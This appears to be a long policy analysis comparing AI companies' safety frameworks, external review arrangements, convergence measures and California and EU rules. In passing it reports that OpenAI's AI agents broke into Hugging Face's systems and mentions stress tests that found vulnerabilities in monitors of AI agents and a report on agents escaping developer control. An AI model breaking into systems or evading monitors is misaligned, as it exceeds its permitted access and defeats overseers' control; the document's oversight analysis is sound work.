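Since version 3.1, Anthropic has stated that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so even where the appendix doesn't require it. It paused the general release of new advanced models that same month, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added in passing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Judged by the seven questions, that statement has a firm verb but specifies almost nothing else. The trigger is the company's own belief, the essay doesn't name who would decide, and the statement isn't in any policy.

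### Anthropic's reasons and the objections to them

Anthropic gave three reasons when it announced version 3.0. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because stronger models had appeared before such studies finished. This evidence was too weak to persuade other companies or governments to act. The second reason was that governments had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little headway at the US federal level.

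The third was that one company might be unable to build the safeguards that later levels would require. Anthropic cited RAND, which judged that meeting its own highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have made the later levels easy to comply with, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

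These reasons don't all support the same change. Ambiguous thresholds are a reason to rewrite the thresholds, or to keep applying safeguards when in doubt, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic says those safeguards were feasible at reasonable cost. The third reason is stronger, because a company that promises to stop until it has done something impossible has promised to stop indefinitely. A supporter of the old policy could answer that the promise was meant to require an indefinite stop if a model is that dangerous and nobody can secure it. Anthropic would point to the collective action problem in reply, and that argument depends on a prediction about what its rivals would do during the pause.

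thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports an exchange about this in October 2026. Nathan Calvin, who had criticised Anthropic's handling of a leaked draft bill, listed version 3 among his grievances, because it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. He also objected that Anthropic had been the first company to write a separate, weaker compliance framework, with no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Amodei replied with decisions that had cost Anthropic something, including strict filtering of biological questions, a delay to its Mythos model and support for California's AI law. thezvi accepted that these were costly, while suspecting that other considerations had forced Anthropic's hand in several cases. They are evidence about the company's character. Calvin's complaint was about what it has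 bound itself to do next time.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* cautiously takes the other side. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice, and that the new risk reports and roadmap add transparency, though they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI worries that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures. Anthropic has given some grounds for this concern. It credits its first policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months, so it could presumably also lead other companies to weaken theirs.

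### Are the companies converging on a weaker promise?

In its report on the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 ratings, Axios said AI companies were retreating from safety pledges. The wording of the halt commitments and competitor clauses supports this more for some companies than for others. Anthropic has clearly retreated, because its commitment to halt used to apply regardless of what rivals did and now depends on their conduct. OpenAI added an exception in April 2025 that wasn't in its first framework, but it attached conditions and kept the instruction to halt at its Critical level. Google DeepMind added a broad exception in February 2025 and removed part of it seven months later. Meta's first framework already included the test of whether harm would occur "without this particular model", so up to October 2025 Meta had no stronger promise to retreat from.

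Microsoft and Amazon also referred to existing tools in the first versions of their frameworks, so half of the six companies shared this kind of comparison with others from the start. The evidence of change comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their frameworks from 2023 or 2024 made little or no reference to competitors, and by April 2025 all three had introduced or widened such a reference. This is a small sample, but these three companies have the longest records.

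The frameworks share a direction but impose different obligations. Suppose a rival releases a model with dangerous biological capabilities and no safeguards, and each company has an equally capable model ready. Under its 2025 text, OpenAI could lower its safeguards, but would have to announce it and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind could relax the security around its model's weights. Meta might conclude that its own model isn't critical, in which case its promise to stop wouldn't apply. Anthropic, under version 3.4, would keep its existing protections and have no duty to delay. No one has identified a provision that would let G42 do less than before.

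The companies now share a permission but differ on what it permits, so this isn't substantive convergence by the test of similar actions under similar conditions. It isn't merely ceremonial either, because the changes reduce what OpenAI and Anthropic have to do in the situation where a promise to stop would hurt them most. The permissions also differ in how visible their use would be. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, and Anthropic has to explain in its risk reports any marginal-risk argument it relies on when the industry's overall risk is high. If Meta applied its test, the model would never be labelled "critical", and outsiders might not learn that a comparison with a rival was the reason.

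## Comparing provisions for external review

A company that promises to stop at a threshold usually decides for itself whether its model has reached the threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. External review lets somebody else check those decisions. But companies describe at least six different jobs as external or third-party review, and a company can promise one without the others.

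### Six jobs for an outsider

| Kind of review | What the outsider does | Access needed | What a bad finding should lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert advice | Comments on a plan, a test or a draft report | The draft | A written answer from the company |
| Testing of models | Measures what a model can do | The model, ideally without its filters | Safeguards for the ability found |
| Stress test of safeguards | Tries to get past filters or monitoring | The working safeguards | Repairs, then another test |
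| Security audit | Checks whether a thief could take the model's weights | Networks, logs and staff | Tighter security |
| Compliance audit | Checks whether the company did what its framework requires | Dated records and staff | Correction and public notice |
| Review of risk judgement | Checks whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion | The full report and the evidence behind it | A new assessment, or a delay |

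Suppose a company's framework requires a written biology exam before every release. A new model scores below the threshold, so the company releases it, but the exam leaves out laboratory work, where the model helps most. A compliance auditor would find nothing wrong, because the company ran the required exam on time. An outside tester who gave novices laboratory tasks would probably find the danger, and so might a reviewer who asked whether the exam result supports the company's conclusion. The company could therefore pass a compliance audit every year and still have the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell described.

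The force of a review also depends on whether the company has to commission it, who picks and pays the reviewer, and whether the company can stop the reviewer from publishing. Reviewers can also receive benefits other than money. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, METR accepts no compensation for its reviews, but companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. A company that disliked a review could withhold both next time.

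### Twelve marks, three high scores

METR found accountability provisions in all twelve frameworks in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored external audit separately, and only G42 (90%), Anthropic (75%) and OpenAI (50%) got more than 25%. On internal audit, seven of the twelve companies scored zero.

The two results don't contradict each other, because METR's broad heading also counts purely internal oversight.

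Stelling and colleagues also looked for a commitment not to interfere with external reviewers' findings, and scored all twelve companies 0% on it. A company could therefore match G42's 90% score by having an annual audit and still edit the auditor's report before anyone else saw it.

### Who decides that a review is due

G42 promises annual audits. Anthropic made a similar promise before its 2026 policy rewrite and has kept it in version 3.4. About once a year, it commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer in the biology example would have no reason to object. But both companies' reviews are scheduled, so neither company can skip one because it thinks nothing is wrong with its models.

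Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is looser. OpenAI works with outsiders to test a model's abilities or safeguards if it judges that a release warrants this and if suitable testers are available. If OpenAI mistakenly concludes that a model is well below the High threshold, it will have little reason to think the release warrants the outside testing that could catch the mistake.

OpenAI has accepted more outside testing than this wording requires. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. An analyst who read only the frameworks would miss this testing, but OpenAI could end it without breaking its framework.

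xAI moved in the other direction. Its draft of February 2025 contained a firmer commitment to outside red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, than the final version of August 2025. The same revision removed specific capability thresholds, so any outside team that xAI did invite would have had less to measure the model against.

### How Anthropic's risk reports get a reviewer

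In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to ask outside experts for input. Version 3 added an external review of the company's risk judgement. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, listed "the move toward external review" among the changes he was excited about.

In version 3.4, Anthropic sets detailed rules for the new review. Outside reviewers receive the company's risk report with only legally required redactions. They assess whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, and whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable, and they say where they disagree. Anthropic asks them to publish their findings. It can hold back confidential information, but reviewers are otherwise free to publish what they like, including concerns about the company's conduct. This comes close to the promise that Stelling and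 colleagues couldn't find in any framework.

Anthropic picks the reviewers, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers may not have relatives, partners or housemates there. The rule on income is looser. Anthropic's example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team that relies completely on work from AI companies for its income and standing, so a firm that earned 90% of its income from them could qualify.

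The review is mandatory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". GovAI calls these conditions narrow and concludes that Anthropic will in the meantime be "grading its own homework". The capability condition has the same weakness as OpenAI's wording, because a model is highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met that threshold, so the rule may apply to its next report.

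The condition on redactions makes some sense, because an appointed reviewer adds less when the public can read nearly everything and any researcher can criticise the report. But a report can leave out important evidence without redacting anything. One section of Anthropic's February 2026 report relied heavily on an internal survey and other unpublished material, yet contained no specific redactions for the reviewer to assess.

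Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review, which may be public or private. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, and thought it should at least do so next time.

The timing weakens the review further. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report, then share it and their decisions with the board and the trust. External reviewers get the report within a week of that, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Their criticism could therefore arrive 37 days after the board received the report, and longer after the decision to go ahead. Anthropic says it will try to have external reviews finished before the board's own review. The rules on external review also don't require Anthropic to answer the reviewer, correct the report or delay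 a model.

### Reviews that outsiders have published

METR has published most of the detailed reviews available. The table sorts its main ones from October 2025 to early November 2026.

| Kind of review | Subject |
|---|---|
| Expert advice | OpenAI's risk experiments on its open-weight model gpt-oss (October 2025) |
| Testing of models | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026); Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) |
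| Stress test of safeguards | Systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic (March 2026) and OpenAI (October 2026) |
| Security audit | None |
| Compliance audit | None |
| Review of risk judgement | Two Anthropic reports on sabotage (October 2025, March 2026); one section of its February 2026 risk report (May 2026); two sections of its August 2026 risk report (October and November 2026) |

All five reviews of risk judgement concern Anthropic, which had no duty to commission them and so did more than its framework requires. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, described the earliest as practice for obligations the company might later have under its policy. In three weeks at each company, the stress testers also found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring and a number in OpenAI's, which reading the frameworks could not have revealed.

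The May 2026 review shows what an outsider can add. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of the company's autonomy tests to be useful, so this conclusion relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

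METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with that survey. The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%, so all 16 employees would have ticked the same box whether they thought the chance was 40% or 1%. Anthropic told participants in the survey's title and introduction that it was using the survey to rule the danger in or out, and a table heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Five people initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question.

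METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. METR said AI could speed up progress enormously, for example by running all the experiments, while humans still chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating an important field. Based on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. A compliance audit could have recorded that Anthropic published its report on time, but could not have judged whether the evidence supported the conclusion. METR dropped two of its criticisms in a second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the passage about the survey.

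The review had considerable limits. METR didn't assess the sections on chemical and biological weapons, and its findings didn't apply to Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos Preview. It started work on 6 March and published on 8 May, nine weeks later, which suggests 30 days will be tight for reviewing a whole report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it requested no redactions and let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way.

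Reviews of other companies are rarer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of AI agents escaping their developers' control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part voluntarily. In the summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An accident investigation doesn't fit any of the six kinds, and a company could usefully promise one in its framework.

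Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI for the investigation but needed six, over three visits. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also acknowledged that their judgement calls in drafting and editing were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, so a reviewer can soften a report even when no company has a veto.

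### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports, but that it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

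Ten days later Anthropic announced its terms with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover.

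| Question | Anthropic's yearly procedural review | Mandatory review of a risk report | METR's embedded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it mandatory? | Yes, under the policy | Under narrow conditions, or if the trust asks | No |
| Who picks the reviewer? | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Anthropic |
| What access? | Not specified | The full report, apart from legal redactions | Close to that of an employee |
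| What is published? | No promise | The reviewer's written findings | METR's reports, with narrow redactions |
| What follows from a bad finding? | Not specified | Not specified | No duty reported |

METR's terms are much better than in May, when Anthropic could have blocked publication of its review. But other evaluators don't get the same terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. In the lowest, evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. In the middle, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. METR is in the highest tier. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that worked with xAI on its test questions, is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more freedom afterwards.

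Anthropic says it controls new evaluators most tightly because it needs to build a working relationship with them, but they also have the least reputation to protect them. An analyst shouldn't count "embedded evaluation" as a single provision, because an evaluator who needs permission to publish is closer to a consultant than to an auditor.

### Which of the new promises bind anyone

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for an external auditor, but the one-page text does not specify how the reviews should work. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has called it "morally binding".

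Illinois has gone further with a law that requires annual audits from 2028.

| Arrangement | What makes a company comply |
|---|---|
| Yearly audits at G42 and Anthropic | Each company's own policy, which it can amend |
| OpenAI's outside testing under its framework | OpenAI's own judgement that a release warrants it |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Public pledges, and whatever contracts the evaluators sign |
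| White House accord's external auditor | Reputation and political pressure |
| Illinois's annual audits from 2028 | State law |

California's framework law could make some of these policy promises enforceable, but Anthropic covers its duties under that law in a separate document. Until 2028, then, most of the outside review in the table will continue only as long as the companies want it. As with any review, the value of the audits in Illinois will depend above all on who picks the auditor and what the auditor may publish.

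### Do the reasons for discretion hold up?

The companies' main worry is that reviewers will leak trade secrets, especially if evaluators later work for a rival. The worry has some basis, since METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information.

Secrecy can justify redacting a passage, but not vetoing a reviewer's conclusions. Anthropic's terms with METR suggest that a company can give up the veto and keep the redactions. Secrecy is also a weaker objection to some kinds of review than to others. A compliance auditor mostly needs dates, test records and minutes of decisions, and can do the job without learning how a model works. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reports that the two companies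 once came close to letting each other test their models. Testing a rival's model reveals far less than working in its offices, but the near-deal suggests that fear of rivals needn't rule out every kind of outside review.

Automated research is the hard case because the evidence a reviewer needs can itself be a trade secret. METR recommended that Anthropic track the efficiency of its algorithms over time, because this could give earlier warning than a survey. Those figures would also show competitors how quickly Anthropic is improving, which is a real reason to limit publication. The best available compromise is probably for an outsider to see the figures and publish only a conclusion. This works only if readers trust the outsider, so a company that keeps the figures secret should give its reviewer more independence.

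The other reason is that there are few qualified reviewers. Anthropic writes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for reviewing risk reports, and calls its approach an experiment. The published record supports this, as one non-profit conducted or took part in most of the reviews described here. GovAI responds that a company could help create such organisations by committing to work with them. Funding has begun to arrive, with METR raising commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture.

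To protect secrets, the companies have considered preventing evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, according to a person who spoke to Reuters. This would make the shortage worse. If the rule applied to whole organisations, METR could not stress-test OpenAI's monitoring while six of its staff were at Anthropic, but if it applied only to individuals, METR would just have to hire more people.

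A shortage of experts also can't explain why so few frameworks include compliance audits. Checking that a test took place before a release, or that the right officer signed a decision, requires auditing skills but very little knowledge of AI. Anthropic promised a yearly check of this kind while treating the review of its risk reports as an experiment, so it evidently thought it could find auditors for the simpler job.

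## Measuring change between versions and the effect of new laws

Most comparisons of safety frameworks describe them at a single date. Showing convergence requires measuring how similar the texts were on at least two dates. Political scientists have worked on the same problem for decades, mostly by asking whether different countries' laws become more alike. Knill's *Introduction* (2005) to a journal issue on the subject defines convergence as any increase in the similarity of a policy's characteristics across a given set of governments over a given period, whatever the cause.

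The definition doesn't specify a measure. *Is There Convergence in Convergence Research?* (Heichel, Pape and Sommerer, 2005) reviewed the empirical studies and found that they often disagree about how much convergence there has been. The review couldn't reach an overall verdict because the studies differed in subject, region, period and method.

### Four ways of becoming more alike

Knill distinguishes four measures, which researchers name with Greek letters:

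- Sigma-convergence: the spread between policies shrinks. This is the most common measure.
- Beta-convergence: laggards catch up by strengthening their policies faster than leaders do.
- Gamma-convergence: the ranking changes.
- Delta-convergence: policies move closer to a chosen model, such as the best performer.

Suppose Firm A's framework scores 30 on a rubric, Firm B's scores 10, and the analyst's model framework would score 60. The firms are 20 points apart and, on average, 40 points from the model framework. The table shows three ways the scores could change.

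| Later scores | Sigma: gap between the firms | Beta: does B improve more than A? | Delta: average distance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 40, B 30 | Falls to 10 | Yes | Falls to 25 |
| A 10, B 10 | Falls to 0 | No, B stays where it was | Rises to 50 |
| A 35, B 60 | Rises to 25 | Yes | Falls to 12.5 |

If both firms end at 10, sigma shows perfect convergence, but only because Firm A dropped its promises. If Firm B overtakes Firm A and reaches 60, the gap between them widens even though both improved. A study that reported only one of the three figures could be accurate but misleading.

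The measured change between versions of a framework depends heavily on the reference they are compared against. Using METR's list of nine elements would mostly measure the spread of a template that METR helped write. The peer ceiling, which combines the best provisions from any framework, rises whenever a framework adds a better one, so a company could improve and still fall further behind. Tracking progress over several years requires a fixed reference, such as one edition of an outside standard.

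### Why dispersion needs a level beside it

The usual figure for sigma-convergence is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is one company's score, $\bar{x}$ is the average score and $N$ is the number of companies. The table applies the formula to the scores that Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve frameworks.

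| Dimension | Average score | Standard deviation | Standard deviation ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 22% | 12.1 points | 0.54 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 11.2 points | 0.54 |
| Risk identification | 17% | 8.0 points | 0.48 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 6.9 points | 0.41 |

The companies look most alike on risk analysis, where the spread in scores is little more than half that for governance. But the scores are close together because they are all low, ranging from 5% to OpenAI's 28%. The frameworks are further from an adequate standard on risk analysis than on governance. Against a fixed benchmark of 50% on every item, the average company falls 33 points short on risk analysis and 28 on governance.

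Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives the coefficient of variation, which partly corrects for low scores. This correction narrows the difference between the two dimensions but doesn't remove it.

The average score matters even more when scores are compared over time. If Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 cut their governance provisions until each scored 20%, the median, the standard deviation would fall from 12.1 to 5.2 points. This would count as strong sigma convergence, even though three of the best governance sections had been weakened. The fall in the average from 22% to 17% would show the decline. Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, recommend reading the two figures together for this reason. A falling spread with a rising average is convergence at the top, and a falling spread with a falling average is convergence at the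 bottom.

Small changes in dispersion between two editions mean little, because part of any change would be noise. For example, Stelling and colleagues give Meta 27% for risk analysis in their tables but 30% in one passage of the text, and using the higher figure raises the standard deviation from 6.9 to 7.3.

### New companies can create or hide a trend

METR found conditions for halting development in all three frameworks it compared in August 2024, and in eight of the twelve it compared in December 2025. A reader could conclude that companies were abandoning their promise to halt development.

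| Group | August 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All frameworks METR compared | 3 of 3 (100%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The nine companies METR added later | Not compared | 5 of 9 (56%) |

The percentage fell because four of the nine companies added to the comparison did not have the condition. The original three are all still marked as having it, although the strength of their promises changed.

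Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008) had the same problem on a larger scale in *Environmental Policy Convergence*. They recorded whether 24 industrialised countries had each of 40 environmental policies in 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000, which instruments the countries used, and, for 21 of the policies, the exact settings, such as the limit on a pollutant. For policies with a binding international standard, the coefficient of variation of the settings rose slightly during the 1990s, from 0.64 to 0.66, when they included every country that had a setting in each year. It fell from 0.67 to 0.52 when they included only countries that already had a setting in 1990. The settings therefore diverged slightly or converged clearly, depending on whether countries that first adopted one after 1990 are included.

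Outliers cause similar trouble. The coefficient for limits on carbon monoxide from cars rose from 0.30 in 1980 to 1.03 in 1990, then fell to 0.27 in 2000. A few extreme countries caused the apparent divergence, and a chart that separated them showed the others converging throughout. With only twelve frameworks, one unusual company can have the same effect, so a study should report every score beside the summary figure.

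To get round these problems, Holzinger and colleagues compared 276 pairs of countries. A pair scores 1 for a policy if both countries have the same one and 0 if they differ. For policy settings, pairs get partial credit according to how close the settings are. Two countries that both lack a policy count as dissimilar, since there is nothing to compare. Applied to AI companies, this rule would prevent developers without frameworks from being counted as in agreement. For METR's row on halting development, the eight companies with a mark form 28 of the 66 possible pairs, so similarity is 42%.

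The pair method also leaves out items on which a pair matched at the start, because that pair can't converge further. On METR's list, this would exclude every pair among the three pioneers, who had the same marks in 2024. Convergence between Anthropic and OpenAI can only show up in a finer measure, such as what their halt commitments require.

### Comparing two versions of one framework

Scores can miss changes that a close reading would catch. Here are two versions of an invented clause by Firm E:

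> 2025: If safeguards fail our tests, the Model Safety Council would delay the release.

> 2026: If safeguards fail our tests, the appropriate governance function may delay the release.

The two sentences share nine of their thirteen words, and both would earn a mark for halting deployment. But changing "would" to "may" turns an intention into an option, so Firm E now complies with its framework whether or not it delays. Replacing the council with an "appropriate governance function," which could be a single manager, also makes the decision harder to trace. Outsiders could have asked who sat on the council and whether it had met.

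Firm E may have had an innocent reason to remove the name, such as merging several committees or not wanting to amend its framework after every reorganisation. That would not explain the weaker verb, so an analyst should record the two edits separately.

The verb matters in real frameworks too. In the final version of its framework, from August 2025, xAI writes that in certain cases it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Stelling and colleagues call this commitment heavily hedged, yet give xAI 50% for halting, their joint highest score. Their scale has only seven steps and combines several qualities, so a company can weaken a verb in its framework without changing its score.

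A careful comparison of two versions could go like this:

1. Line up the matching passages, which text-reuse tools can do, and search the company's other documents, such as Anthropic's roadmap and risk reports, for anything that has vanished.
2. For each changed passage, record who acts, what triggers the action, which verb applies, any number or named standard, and any exception.
3. Mark each change as stronger, weaker or unclear, and keep the marks separate. A better security section doesn't cancel a weaker promise to stop.
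4. Ask a second person to mark the changes without knowing which version is newer, since someone who expects a retreat is likely to find one.
5. Write down the reason the company gave, if it gave one.

New text needs the same scrutiny as deleted text. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework includes capability levels for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. But the company calls these levels "exploratory" and doesn't attach any criteria for accepting the risk. A framework can grow this way without requiring the company to do anything more.

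### Why a change log matters

Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They argue that outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from retreat unless companies publish change logs that give reasons.

A company might remove a numerical threshold because it has learned that the test behind it no longer distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones, or because its next model is about to cross it. The edit would look the same in either case. A useful log entry would give the old and new wording, the date, the reason and the evidence for that reason. If the company says the test had stopped working, other researchers can check whether recent models all score near the top and whether the company replaced the threshold with anything.

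A change log is the company's own account, and Anthropic's website and log contained conflicting descriptions of how much version 3.1 of its safety framework had changed. An analyst should compare the versions before reading the log.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Analysts should therefore increasingly have a dated reason for each important edit, which they can compare with what the company does next. However, the company still decides which changes are material and writes the justification itself.

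### What California and the EU require

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies), compares nine approaches to governing frontier models, with analysis up to June 2026. The nine include six US state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice and the Seoul commitments. All nine share four duties: writing a safety framework, publishing at least part of it, assessing risks and reducing them.

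They differ much more on which models, risks and harms they cover, as SB 53 and the Code show.

| Subject | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | Write it, implement it, comply with it and publish it | Supply it to the EU AI Office |
| Thresholds | Describe how the company defines and assesses them; several tiers are optional | Define tiers for each identified systemic risk; they must be measurable and based on capabilities, and the model must not have reached at least one |
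| Risks | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes with little human control | Also wider risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation |
| Harm | Many deaths or very large economic damage | Also disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental harm |
| Incidents | Reporting rules that depend on severity | Reporting rules that depend on severity |
| Unacceptable risk | No duty to shut a model down | Go ahead only if the company determines that the risk is acceptable |

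SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Outside evaluation is optional, but a company must disclose whether it used any. Legislators added a requirement for an outside evaluator in July 2025 and removed it before the bill became law. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. CSIS reports that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes a shutdown requirement.

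It also finds that the bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did. Anthropic published a model set of rules for legislators while they were debating these bills. So when a company's framework resembles the law, legislators may have copied what companies were already doing.

### A duty to describe and a duty to measure

SB 53 requires companies to describe how they approach thresholds. Suppose three firms comply. One says that a model crosses a threshold when novices using it complete twice as many steps of a test. Another compares each model with its competitors' products. The third says that its scientists decide case by case. After the law takes effect, all three frameworks have a section on thresholds, so METR's count would rise even though the firms agree only on including that section.

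Requiring measurable tiers should rule out the third firm's answer. A company must also have a tier that its model hasn't reached, so if its newest model passes its highest threshold, it has to write another. But the first two firms could both comply and still release the same model under different rules, because the Code doesn't set a common level.

The Code's rule on acceptable risk goes further because it governs what a company does as well as what it writes. A signatory that finds a risk unacceptable can't just report it and continue. But each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two signatories could stop at very different points.

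SB 53 may even discourage precise commitments, because the state can fine a company for violating its own framework. A regulator could prove that a company broke a promise to test every model within three months, but would find it almost impossible to prove a violation if the company had only said it "may consider" further tests. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, and argue that frameworks are supposed to provide this kind of accountability. They also note that what would legally count as a violation remains unclear. A cautious lawyer would probably recommend vague wording until a court or regulator settles that.

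The strongest counterargument is that the law was designed mainly to produce information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a law under which companies are trusted to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies can verify their claims. On this view, variety between frameworks is useful for now, because legislators can see which practices work before they require any of them. That depends on companies writing enough for anyone to verify. The report, published in November 2026, lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make.

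### Have the frameworks changed since?

The timing suggests that the laws had some effect. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, three months after California's governor signed SB 53. By July 2026 all five large developers had new or updated texts. None have been reported from the other seven companies, most of which are probably less exposed to the laws.

The frameworks' contents have changed less clearly. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers manipulation, as the Code does, but does not define levels for it. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 added a lower biological threshold but did not define where it ends and the higher one begins. Neither change comes close to defining a measurable tier. The laws seem to have led companies to add documents and topics faster than numerical thresholds.

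Some voluntary policies have moved in a different direction from the legal documents. Two months after publishing its compliance framework, Anthropic removed its unilateral promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Researchers who counted only the new legal documents would conclude that the company was promising more, and would miss that it had withdrawn its most demanding promise from the policy. Reading only the policy would show the withdrawal but not the new commitments.

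### Separating the law from imitation

Companies might write similar clauses because a law required it, because they copied each other, or because they faced the same problem and found the same answer. In their study of environmental policy, Holzinger and colleagues could partly separate these explanations because only some policies had binding international standards.

By 2000, the average similarity between two countries was 0.67 for the policies with binding standards and 0.45 for the other policies. On binding policies, pairs of EU members converged by about 7.7 percentage points more per decade than other pairs, after allowing for factors such as trade and income. EU membership made no detectable difference on the other policies. Contact through international organisations was linked to convergence on whether countries had a policy, but its link to convergence on the policy's settings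 was weak and slightly negative.

If companies behave like these countries, imitation will lead them to adopt the same headings, but it will take binding rules to bring their numbers together. Holzinger and Knill give a plausible reason in *Theoretical framework*. Two governments agree on having a policy as soon as both respond to a problem, but they could set a limit at infinitely many levels. The data fit this explanation, since average similarity is 0.65 for having a policy and 0.33 for its settings. There are exceptions, such as Hungary, which copied Germany's strict limits on heavy metals in industrial waste water although no international law required it.

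An analyst could apply the same logic to the frameworks by sorting provisions according to which law requires them.

| Provision | SB 53 | EU Code | What its spread would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A section on thresholds | Required | Required | Either law, or imitation |
| Measurable tiers | Not required | Required | The Code, if mainly signatories adopt them |
| Manipulation as a risk | Not required | Covered | The Code, if mainly signatories add it |
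| An exception for what competitors do | Not required | Not required | Imitation or shared commercial pressure |

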